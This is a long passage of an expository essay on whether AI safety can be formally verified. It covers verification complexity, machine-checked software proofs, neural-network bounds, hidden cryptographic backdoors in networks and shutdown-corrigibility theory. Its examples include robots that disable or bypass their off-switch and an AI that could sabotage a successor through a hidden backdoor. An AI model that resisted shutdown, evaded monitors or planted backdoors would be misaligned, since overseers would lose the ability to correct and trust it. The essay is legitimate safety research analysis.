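Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle somebody could list them all and check whether the machine can reach a bad one. Kang and Kim accept that this makes the safety of a real machine decidable. But even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

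Checking every input to a language model is just as hopeless. Suppose a model uses 100,000 different tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text, and takes inputs 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible inputs is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

If every atom in the observable universe were a computer that had checked 10¹⁸ inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10¹¹⁶ inputs, or one in every 10⁴⁸⁸⁴ possible inputs.

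These numbers make it impossible to check cases one at a time, but a shortcut may still be possible, such as the proof about the robot's gripper, which examines no individual state. Complexity theory addresses whether a fast shortcut exists for every system of a certain kind.

### How hard verification is in the worst case

A typical verification question about a neural network is whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a forbidden range. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. If we knew which ReLUs were passing numbers on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could answer the question quickly. But *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

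Anyone can quickly check a proposed bad input by running the network. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and the hardest of them are NP-complete. A method that could quickly solve every case of one NP-complete problem could be adapted to quickly solve every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) credit Guy Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

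Bournez and colleagues show that certifying a network becomes harder when it runs repeatedly on its own output, as it may in a robot's controller. For every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), they construct a network that simulates it this way, using at most four ReLUs in each layer.

The network has to store the machine's tape, a string of zeros and ones, in a single number. Ordinary binary notation can give different tapes the same number, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal. Bournez and colleagues instead use base 4, writing 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so the tape 011 becomes 0.133. This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with different digits, so the network can read the first digit even though its output cannot jump as its input changes. Some numbers in the input range don't represent a tape, and one of the network's outputs flags them if the simulation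 reads an invalid digit.

The undecidability result for these networks requires exact arithmetic. A chip that stored the network's four numbers in 32 bits each would have at most 2¹²⁸ states, so its behaviour would eventually repeat.

The worst case is also severe for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified version in which each position in the text draws information from exactly one other position. They prove that deciding whether any input makes the transformer answer "yes", which could stand for a violation, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. They prove the same for deciding whether two transformers answer "yes" to the same inputs, as an owner would do to find out whether an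 update had changed anything.

The proof uses transformers that can check extremely long counts. In a small example, the input must list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, and the transformer checks that each number is one more than the last. Longer inputs can arrange such lists in rows, with the transformer comparing each entry with the one in the same place in the row above. This lets a modest transformer reject every input shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols and still accept a longer one. For *n* = 10, the shortest accepted input has at least 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

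The table gives the worst-case difficulty of finding out whether a bad output is possible.

| System | Limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with layers of at most 4 | One run | NP-complete |
| The same kind of network, run repeatedly | Number of steps comparable to the length of the question | NP-complete |
| The same kind of network, run repeatedly | Any stated number of steps | NEXP-complete |
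| The same kind of network, run repeatedly | None | Undecidable |
| Simplified transformer | None on input length | EXPSPACE-complete |

The step limit matters because a billion takes only ten digits to write, so a short question can concern a very long run. It has been proven that no method can quickly solve every case of a NEXP-complete or EXPSPACE-complete problem, whereas this is only widely believed for NP-complete problems. Bergsträßer and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Marco Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for more common kinds of transformer if their numbers have unlimited precision.

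Real language models accept inputs only up to some length, so a violation that appears only on inputs of 10³⁰⁸ symbols can't occur in practice. With a reasonable limit on length, a bad input is again quick to check, and the problem is back in NP. It is also unclear whether training ever produces transformers that count like this. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that can't, since these may be easier to verify. Practical verifiers already handle many feed-forward networks, even though verifying them is hard in the worst case.

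Translating a transformer into a simpler kind of machine does not avoid the difficulty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a method that needs a table whose size grows as the number of tokens in the vocabulary raised to twice the length of the sequences considered. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and sequences of length three, the table has around 10³⁰ entries.

### Checking a limited stretch of time

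Nayebi proposes limiting the time that a check covers. Over an unlimited future, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate his conditions for accepting correction. He proves that this remains true even if the checker can consult an oracle that solves the halting problem, provided the agents can consult it too. He states that if the check covers only a fixed number of steps, a randomised procedure can check any agent in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

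Nayebi states the result for agents whose probability of a violation is exactly zero. Repeated trials can detect violations that are not too rare, but they cannot establish that the probability is zero. Suppose the robot tosses 300 coins and disables its switch only if they match a pattern hidden in its code. The chance of a match is about one in 10⁹⁰, so no feasible number of trials will reveal the violation.

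Reading the code may not help either. The robot could treat the coins as a guess at the solution to a logic puzzle, and disable its switch only if the guess is right. Deciding whether the probability that it disables the switch is zero then means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-complete for suitable puzzles. Taken literally, Nayebi's result would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. The result is much more plausible if it applies only to violations above some chosen probability.

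Nayebi's summary recommends checking short periods repeatedly. If a robot's owner repeats the check each day before letting it act, this would catch a robot that waits until tomorrow to misbehave, but not one that starts a fire in the last minute of today's period if the fire reaches the switch tomorrow. Today's check must therefore also exclude states from which a later violation is unavoidable, and somebody has to describe those states.

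### Stronger claims of impossibility

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) represents an AI system's input, its output and the relevant safety policy as one string of symbols. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify all compliant strings above any given complexity.

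His theorem is about a different statement, "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*". For large enough *n*, no sound theory can prove this of any particular *x*. If one could, a short program could search through its proofs until it found such a proof, then print that *x*. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to specify that *n* is a million. It would print a string whose complexity is supposedly more than a million bits, although the program is only about 10,020 bits long.

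This shows only that the theory can't prove that *x* is complex, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s. The theory may still be able to prove that *x* complies. For example, if the policy forbids the command "disable switch", a simple program can read a log of a million random commands and confirm that this one is absent, however complex the log is. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, but if his conclusion were right, a fixed checker could not accept all such proofs.

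Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify the lasting safety of a fully general AI. He grants that any single finite system can be checked in principle, but objects to Melo and colleagues that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. But a robot's makers don't need such a list, because they only have to cover the states that their own robot can reach. If its memory is fixed, these states include every version of its code, because rewritten code has to fit in the same memory. If the robot could buy more memory, its makers would need a further argument.

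He also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete (approving every system that meets the specification) and fast all at once. This is correct for sufficiently expressive systems under standard assumptions. However, makers don't need completeness, because they can redesign a robot that the verifier rejects.

His argument about self-modification contains a more important error. He considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one. He proves that, under some technical conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. He then concludes that lasting safety can be certified only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

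A counterexample meets all his conditions. The safety property is "gives an answer for every input", which he uses in one of his examples. The rule runs the present version on input 0. If the answer is 0, the next version adds *y* to the present version's answer for each input *y*. Otherwise, the next version never answers anything. This rule turns a program that always answers 1 into an unsafe one. But it turns a program that always answers 0 into one that answers *y*, then 2*y*, then 3*y*, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, and a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe. Likewise, a coffee robot could rewrite its recipes every night for ever and still be unable to alter the motor code that protects its switch.

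Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any verifier that sees only a finite sample of a system's behaviour will approve some systems that misbehave outside the sample, unless it rejects systems whose sampled behaviour is faultless. This is a fair warning about tests, but he extends it to every verifier that finishes, arguing that it can inspect only finitely many behaviours. A verifier that reads the code can cover infinitely many cases with one argument, just as a line of algebra can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even. A small program can also check a proof that a much more capable system found, so a supervisor need not always be as powerful as the AI it supervises, contrary to his assumption.

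Großmann (2026) acknowledges in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that the complexity results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He still thinks they count against general guarantees of alignment in open-ended use. However, the undecidability theorems are about procedures that cover every AI system, whereas a robot's owner wants a guarantee that covers every situation for one robot. The same distinction limits Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees.

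Großmann's better objections, about inaccurate world models and small failure rates that add up, do not depend on computability. For example, the proof about the coffee robot's gripper holds for every program the robot could run, but it does not rule out the robot hitting the switch with a thrown cup.

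## What has been proved about real software and real neural networks

The proof that the coffee robot's gripper never reaches the switch depends on the motor code being correct, since a bug there could let a forbidden movement through. Researchers can now prove a great deal about code like this, because AI systems do most of the proving, but they can prove much less about the neural network that decides where the gripper should go.

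### From tests to theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries, feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs about software, turned many of these tests into theorems. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries' compiled code. Proofs of this kind had previously taken experts years.

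The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test hands data to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarises what Claude proved about each one:

*For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory set aside for the purpose. An assertion is a check that programmers put in the code, such as "the number of cups is not negative". No fuzzer could try every possible input under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For example, if a library copies the name of a recipe into a space for 100 letters, a fuzzer may never try a valid recipe with a name of 101 letters. A proof that the copying loop always stops by the hundredth letter covers names of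 every length.

The fuzz tests already contained the properties to be proved, so nobody had to invent 239 specifications. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a formal proof checker. Rocq's small core checked every step, so accepting the proofs doesn't require trusting Claude's reasoning.

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts Georges Gonthier's 2005 machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines.

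Long proofs need organisation as well as skill. Anthropic had teams of Claude agents write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In several early attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, and they used this map to decide what to prove next.

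A library with a bug that can crash it cannot be correctly proved crash-free, so attempting the proof tends to expose the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so anyone running the old one has no guarantee. Claude could not complete the proofs for some other targets, and Anthropic published the specifications for those targets so that others could try.

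Two further proofs covered more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal specification of how Python programs should behave. To test that specification, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results matched for 99.95 per cent of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

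### What the software proofs assume

These theorems are about real compiled code, which is a large advance on theorems about idealised agents, but the machine running the code is still a mathematical model. Anthropic and Theorem modelled a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time and contains its own copy of every library it uses. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared copies of other libraries when the program runs.

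Moving verification from RISC-V to x86, a more common type of processor, is hard. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that a routine for checking whether two pieces of text are the same has 14 instructions in its RISC-V version and 316 in its x86 version. Leip's team proved a property of one complete x86 program, from launch to exit. They assumed a particular model of processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside. Their theorem also allows the program to crash during startup.

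The properties are narrow too. A recipe library that reads "1 cup" as "100 cups" and then exits normally satisfies the no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, which are violations of an unwritten rule about how the software should work. They rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. To rule them out by proof, somebody has to write the rule down, and people often write it down wrongly. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs with proofs of correctness, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one.

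Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the audit supports their conclusion. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". He also argues that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users, much as a car's seat is harder to specify than its engine. What people want from an AI system's goals seems similarly hard to specify.

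Developers might be able to use the same methods to prove that the software that runs a language model never crashes and multiplies every matrix correctly. But the network's weights are data that this software reads. A proof that the software computes exactly the function the weights define would not show what that function does.

### Bounds on a network's output

Some tools prove things about the weights themselves. Suppose the coffee robot uses a tiny network to keep a cup level. Its input *x* is the cup's tilt, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and its output *y* is how fast the gripper turns to correct it. The network has two ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero:

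a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

The makers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5, because a faster turn would spill the coffee. The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 1.5, because the separate ranges for *a* and *b* don't record that the two are never both above zero.

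A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, the height of the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two *x* terms cancel, and the makers have their proof without testing any individual tilt. In larger networks, the straight lines may be too loose for a proof. The verifier then picks a unit and considers its on and off cases separately, which tightens the bounds in each case. The number of cases can double with every unit it splits, so the worst-case difficulty described earlier is also a practical problem.

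Verifiers of this kind compete every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million weights, though the organisers have included an image classifier with about 138 million. Large language models often have more than a thousand times as many. The verifiers can contain bugs, and the competition deducts far more points for a wrong answer than it awards for a right one.

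Many of the competition's problems are about robustness. The verifier takes one picture, say of the off-switch, and tries to prove that the network will give it the same label if the brightness of each pixel changes by no more than some small amount. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't establish anything about goals. A robot that reliably recognises its off-switch may use that ability to keep away from the switch or to find and break it. Robustness doesn't show that the labels are correct either, since a network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only pictures almost identical to the original.

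Verifiers can also prove more interesting properties when a network has few inputs and each has a clear meaning. A standard set of problems, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses 45 small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One specification is that the network must not advise that all is clear if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This covers a whole class of dangerous situations, and people could write it because "straight ahead and approaching" is a range of values for a few of the inputs. Nobody knows how to write "the user is about to switch me off" as a range of values for the words in a conversation.

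### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who both worked on the 2026 software proofs, had earlier tried to prove things about neural networks by first working out how the networks compute their answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they and their colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy.

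There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives each model's exact accuracy, but it is the longest possible proof, and the same approach is infeasible for a language model. Shorter proofs use the fact that these transformers attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The weights show how much more attention each number gets than any smaller one, and how strongly attending to a number favours that number as the answer. A proof can then treat a large group of inputs together, such as all those with the same largest and next-largest numbers, and check only the worst case in the group.

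Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and compared the limits they gave. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, because if the worst case in a group fails, the proof has to count the whole group as wrong. Shortening a proof weakened the limit less when the researchers understood the model more accurately. This gives interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, a test it usually lacks. A correct and complete explanation should shorten the proof without weakening the limit much.

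The main obstacle to these proofs was small errors with no pattern. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and a proof must assume the worst case for every mismatch. Suppose the right answer scores 5 points higher than the next-best answer, and a proof makes three approximations that could each be off by 2 points. In practice the errors would mostly cancel, but in the worst case they add up to 6, so the proof fails. Such errors can build up across the many layers of a large model.

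Progress since then has been on other small tasks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same networks, which showed that people understood the networks less well than they had thought.

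Even a 95 per cent guarantee on a large model would only be an average, so the model could do anything on one input in twenty, and those could be the inputs that matter most.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hopes to replace the worst-case assumption with a best guess. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu look for general rules for what they call heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating things as unrelated, then corrects the estimate when somebody points out a connection.

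Number theorists have long reasoned like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About 1 in ln *n* of the numbers near *n* are prime. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were unrelated, there would be about 6,250 twin prime pairs below a million. But they are related, since if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2. Correcting for this and for similar effects of division by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 8,250. This is very close to the actual number, 8,169, although the argument doesn't prove any limit on how wrong the estimate could be.

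A heuristic argument about a network would assume that small patternless errors cancel, as they usually do. ARC hopes such arguments will help estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose the coffee robot grabs the switch only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high once in 100,000 cases. Treating the signals as independent gives a first estimate of one grab in ten billion cases. A tester would need billions of trials to check that directly.

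*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for this kind of problem on small transformers. One method modelled the network's internal activity and extrapolated from it, which is close to what ARC has in mind. Another searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. Both did better than ordinary random sampling, so extrapolation is workable on a small scale, but the search, a more conventional method, did better than the extrapolation.

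A heuristic estimate is not a guarantee, and it can be wrong when events presumed independent are connected. Steam fogged the robot's two cameras at the same moment, so they were far less reliable together than the presumption of independence implied. Similarly, if the two internal signals rise together for a reason that nobody has noticed, a probability estimated at one in ten billion may really be one in 100,000. The approach therefore depends on finding the important connections, which somebody may have deliberately hidden.

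### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that somebody can hide a backdoor in a neural network very well. A backdoor is a secret way of changing an input slightly so that the network gives whatever answer the person who planted it wants.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a part to the network that checks the fine detail of the input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, produces the output the attacker wants. Testers without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor, however many inputs they tried. This works for any network, but an inspector who can read the weights might notice the extra part.

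Another construction defeats that inspector as well, but only for certain simple ways of training a network. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe, no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even given all the weights and the training data.

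A fast verifier that checks the finished weights can't distinguish honest networks trained in this way from those with backdoors, so it must approve both about equally often. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never approves a network with a backdoor, it must therefore reject nearly all the honest ones too.

The theorem is about deliberate sabotage. It doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything, and nobody has used cryptography to hide a bad goal that a system picked up by accident. But a capable AI system that trains its own successor could sabotage it this way. An inspector could rule out this particular trick without having to detect it in the weights if the random numbers came from a public source that nobody controls and a record showed that the developers used them correctly. The owner may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML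 Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives ways to do this when the right answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a linear formula.

### Reading a model without fully explaining it

A compact proof about a large model would need a nearly complete explanation of how the model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had turned out to be difficult. His team, one of the groups that had worked hardest on such explanations, now favours work that can improve safety within 18 months.

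Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language have worked better. Lindsey reported that Anthropic already uses monitors built on these tools to watch its models in use, but that his team does not yet think the monitors are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation may leave out something important, or be fluent but wrong. If a monitor reports that the robot is thinking about the off-switch, its makers have good reason to look more closely, but they learn less when it reports no such thought, because nobody has proved a limit on how often it misses one.

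The change seems sensible for a company that has to decide which models to release this year. But it means that the most useful tools for interpreting large models provide evidence rather than proof, while the methods that produce proofs still work mainly on networks too small to have worrying goals.

### The missing statement

Larger networks and faster verifiers would not be enough to turn these results into a proof about a goal. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved a property that they could write in one line, "the output is the largest of the four numbers." Suppose interpretability researchers find a quantity inside the coffee robot's network that rises as its gripper nears the off-switch. They might well prove that the network orders the gripper to stop whenever this quantity passes 10, but that theorem would be about a number and a motor command, not about the robot's goal.

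To make it a theorem about a final goal, they would also have to show that the number tracks the real switch in situations the robot has not met. And they would have to show that the robot stops because it values leaving the switch alone, not because stopping currently helps it get something else. The causal definition of an instrumental goal could express that difference, but it starts from a utility function and a diagram of the agent's beliefs. Nobody knows how to derive either from the weights of a large network, so there is not yet a precise statement about the robot's goal for Claude to prove or for Rocq to check.

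## Designs proved to accept correction and shutdown

Nobody can yet derive a large network's goal from its weights, so some researchers instead specify a goal for which accepting shutdown is provably the best policy. They leave open how to train a system to have that goal. The coffee robot's goal wouldn't have to be perfect if its owner could always switch the robot off and correct it.

### The conditions for corrigibility

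Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the reasons a rational agent would normally have to resist. For a system with a shutdown button, they set five conditions:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or try to get people to press it.
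4. Any successor or helper it builds also meets these conditions.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal competently.

The third condition is needed because a robot that wanted to be off might deliberately alarm its owner into switching it off. The fifth rules out a robot that never does anything, which would satisfy the other four. More generally, Soares and colleagues want corrigible systems not to deceive their programmers, and to repair safety measures that break.

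### Paying the robot for being switched off

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, gives the robot extra utility when somebody presses its switch. The amount is set so that the robot's expected utility is the same whether or not anybody presses the switch.

The coffee robot faces a one-in-ten chance that somebody will press its switch, and disabling the switch gives it an expected utility of 0.98. If it leaves the switch alone and nobody presses it, the coffee is certain to arrive on time, which has a utility of 1, so the reward for being switched off should also be 1. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, which is more than 0.98, so the robot leaves it alone. With a reward of 0.7, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.97, so the robot would disable it. With a reward of 1.2, the robot would press the switch itself.

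An exact payment has an awkward consequence. Let *q* be the probability that somebody presses the switch, N the utility the robot expects if nobody does, and S the utility it expects from being off. The payment is N − S, so the robot's expected utility is

(1 − q)·N + q·(S + N − S) = N.

The robot therefore plans as if nobody will press the switch. If the cable to the switch is in the way of the kettle, it will cut the cable to save a few seconds. It won't spend time repairing a broken switch, and it will build a successor without one if that is easier. It would even stake every bean in the house on nobody pressing the switch, just to win one extra cup, because the compensation would cover its losses if somebody did.

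Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists three aims for the method. The AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent people from pressing it, and should not want to make them press it. The method achieves the last two but not the first. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that any proposal met all their conditions, and called the problem "wide-open".

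*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, but Holtman warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

### Deferring because the owner may know better

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, published the off-switch game, a small version of Russell's assistance game. The robot wants whatever its owner wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that is worth *u* to the owner, and it has three choices:

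- acting at once, worth E[u] on average
- switching itself off, worth 0
- proposing the action and letting the owner switch it off, worth E[max(u, 0)], because an owner who knows *u* allows the action only when *u* is positive

Since max(u, 0) is never less than *u* or 0, letting the owner decide is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

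Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to an owner who vetoes the action exactly when it is bad is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot thinks the action is good with some other probability *p* of at least one half, the same calculation shows that it defers only while *e* is below 1 − p. In other words, the owner has to be less likely to make a mistake than the robot thinks its own proposal is. A robot that has studied its owner for years and is 99 per cent sure of its plan will defer only to an owner who is wrong less than once in a hundred times. As the robot learns more about what its owner wants, it has less reason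 to leave the switch alone.

That is a problem if the robot's confidence is unjustified. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that this can happen when programmers make mistakes in the list of preferences the robot considers possible or in its model of how people behave. If every set of preferences on the list favours making coffee, then *p* is 1, and the robot will not defer to anybody who ever makes a mistake, so an owner who hates coffee would be unable to stop it.

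The philosopher Sven Neth added two objections in 2025. The robot may not value learning about its owner's preferences, since some theories of rational choice allow an agent to turn down free information. Even if it does, it may not be certain that the owner's decision will reveal what the owner prefers.

### When the robot and its owner know different things

The original game also assumes that the owner knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption. They found that a robot may avoid shutdown even if it shares its owner's goals exactly and the owner is perfectly rational.

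Suppose the robot plans to start the espresso machine. Only the robot can detect whether the machine is running quietly today, and only the owner knows whether the baby is asleep. The four combinations of these conditions are equally likely, and the table gives the value of making coffee in each.

| | Baby awake | Baby asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Machine quiet | 4 | 1 |
| Machine noisy | 2 | −8 |

If the robot always asks, the owner has to average over the two states of the machine. The owner says yes when the baby is awake, because making coffee is then worth 3 on average, and no when the baby is asleep, because it would be worth −3.5 on average. Always asking is therefore worth 1.5. The robot can do better by making coffee without asking when the machine is quiet and asking only when it is noisy. The owner then knows that the machine is noisy whenever the robot asks, and vetoes the coffee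 only when the noise would wake the baby. This policy is worth 1.75 and is the best available, and it bypasses the off-switch half the time.

Giving the owner more information can make the robot defer less. Suppose the owner has no baby monitor and can't tell whether the baby is asleep. The best plan is to make coffee only when the machine is quiet, which is worth 1.25. The robot can carry out this plan by asking when the machine is quiet and switching itself off when it is noisy. The owner will always say yes, so the robot gains nothing by bypassing the switch. Once the owner buys a baby monitor, asking becomes worthwhile when the machine is noisy, and the robot stops asking when it is quiet.

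If the robot could tell its owner that the machine was quiet, it could ask every time and still get 1.75. But Garber and colleagues note that the shared payoff may not capture everything the owner cares about, and if it doesn't, the owner has lost a veto they might have needed.

### A theorem about robots with ordinary preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 what happens if the designer relies on neither compensation nor uncertainty. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first of his theorems. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent:

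- has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available
- prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better
- does not care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between
- plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later
- does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result

Such an agent will reliably prevent a press of the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof is short because the three actions differ only in how likely they make the better outcome. This theorem applies to every agent that meets its conditions, unlike the theorems about instrumental goals that most final goals share. Two further theorems show that such agents will often make sacrifices to control the button,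 and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to shut down. His dog drops something disgusting when he asks, although it would rather eat it. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind disobeying them, which contradicts Thornley's last assumption. He concludes that the theorem doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe, unless someone also shows that those agents care little about what people want.

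He is right that the theorem doesn't show how likely that is. But anyone who wants a guarantee has to prove that the robot does care about the request. If it treats the request as evidence, the difficulties of the off-switch game return, and it may decide that its owner is mistaken. A robot that acquired the wrong goal in training, which is the kind its owner most needs to be able to switch off, may not care about the request at all.

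### Having no preference about when to stop

Making a robot indifferent between being on and being off can keep it from pursuing its goal competently. Suppose it is indifferent between stopping after one hour with four cups made and stopping after two hours with six. If it is also indifferent between the one-hour option and stopping after two hours with seven cups, then, because its indifference is transitive, it doesn't care whether it makes six cups or seven.

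Thornley's remedy is to give the robot incomplete preferences. Someone may be unable to choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter, and still be unable to choose if the nurse's salary goes up by a pound. This person lacks a preference rather than being indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose nursing once it paid a pound more. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that end in shutdown after the same length of time, a condition they call POST. Such a robot prefers seven cups in two hours to six cups in two hours, but has no preference between any one-hour option and any two-hour option. When it has to choose between options of different lengths, it chooses at random.

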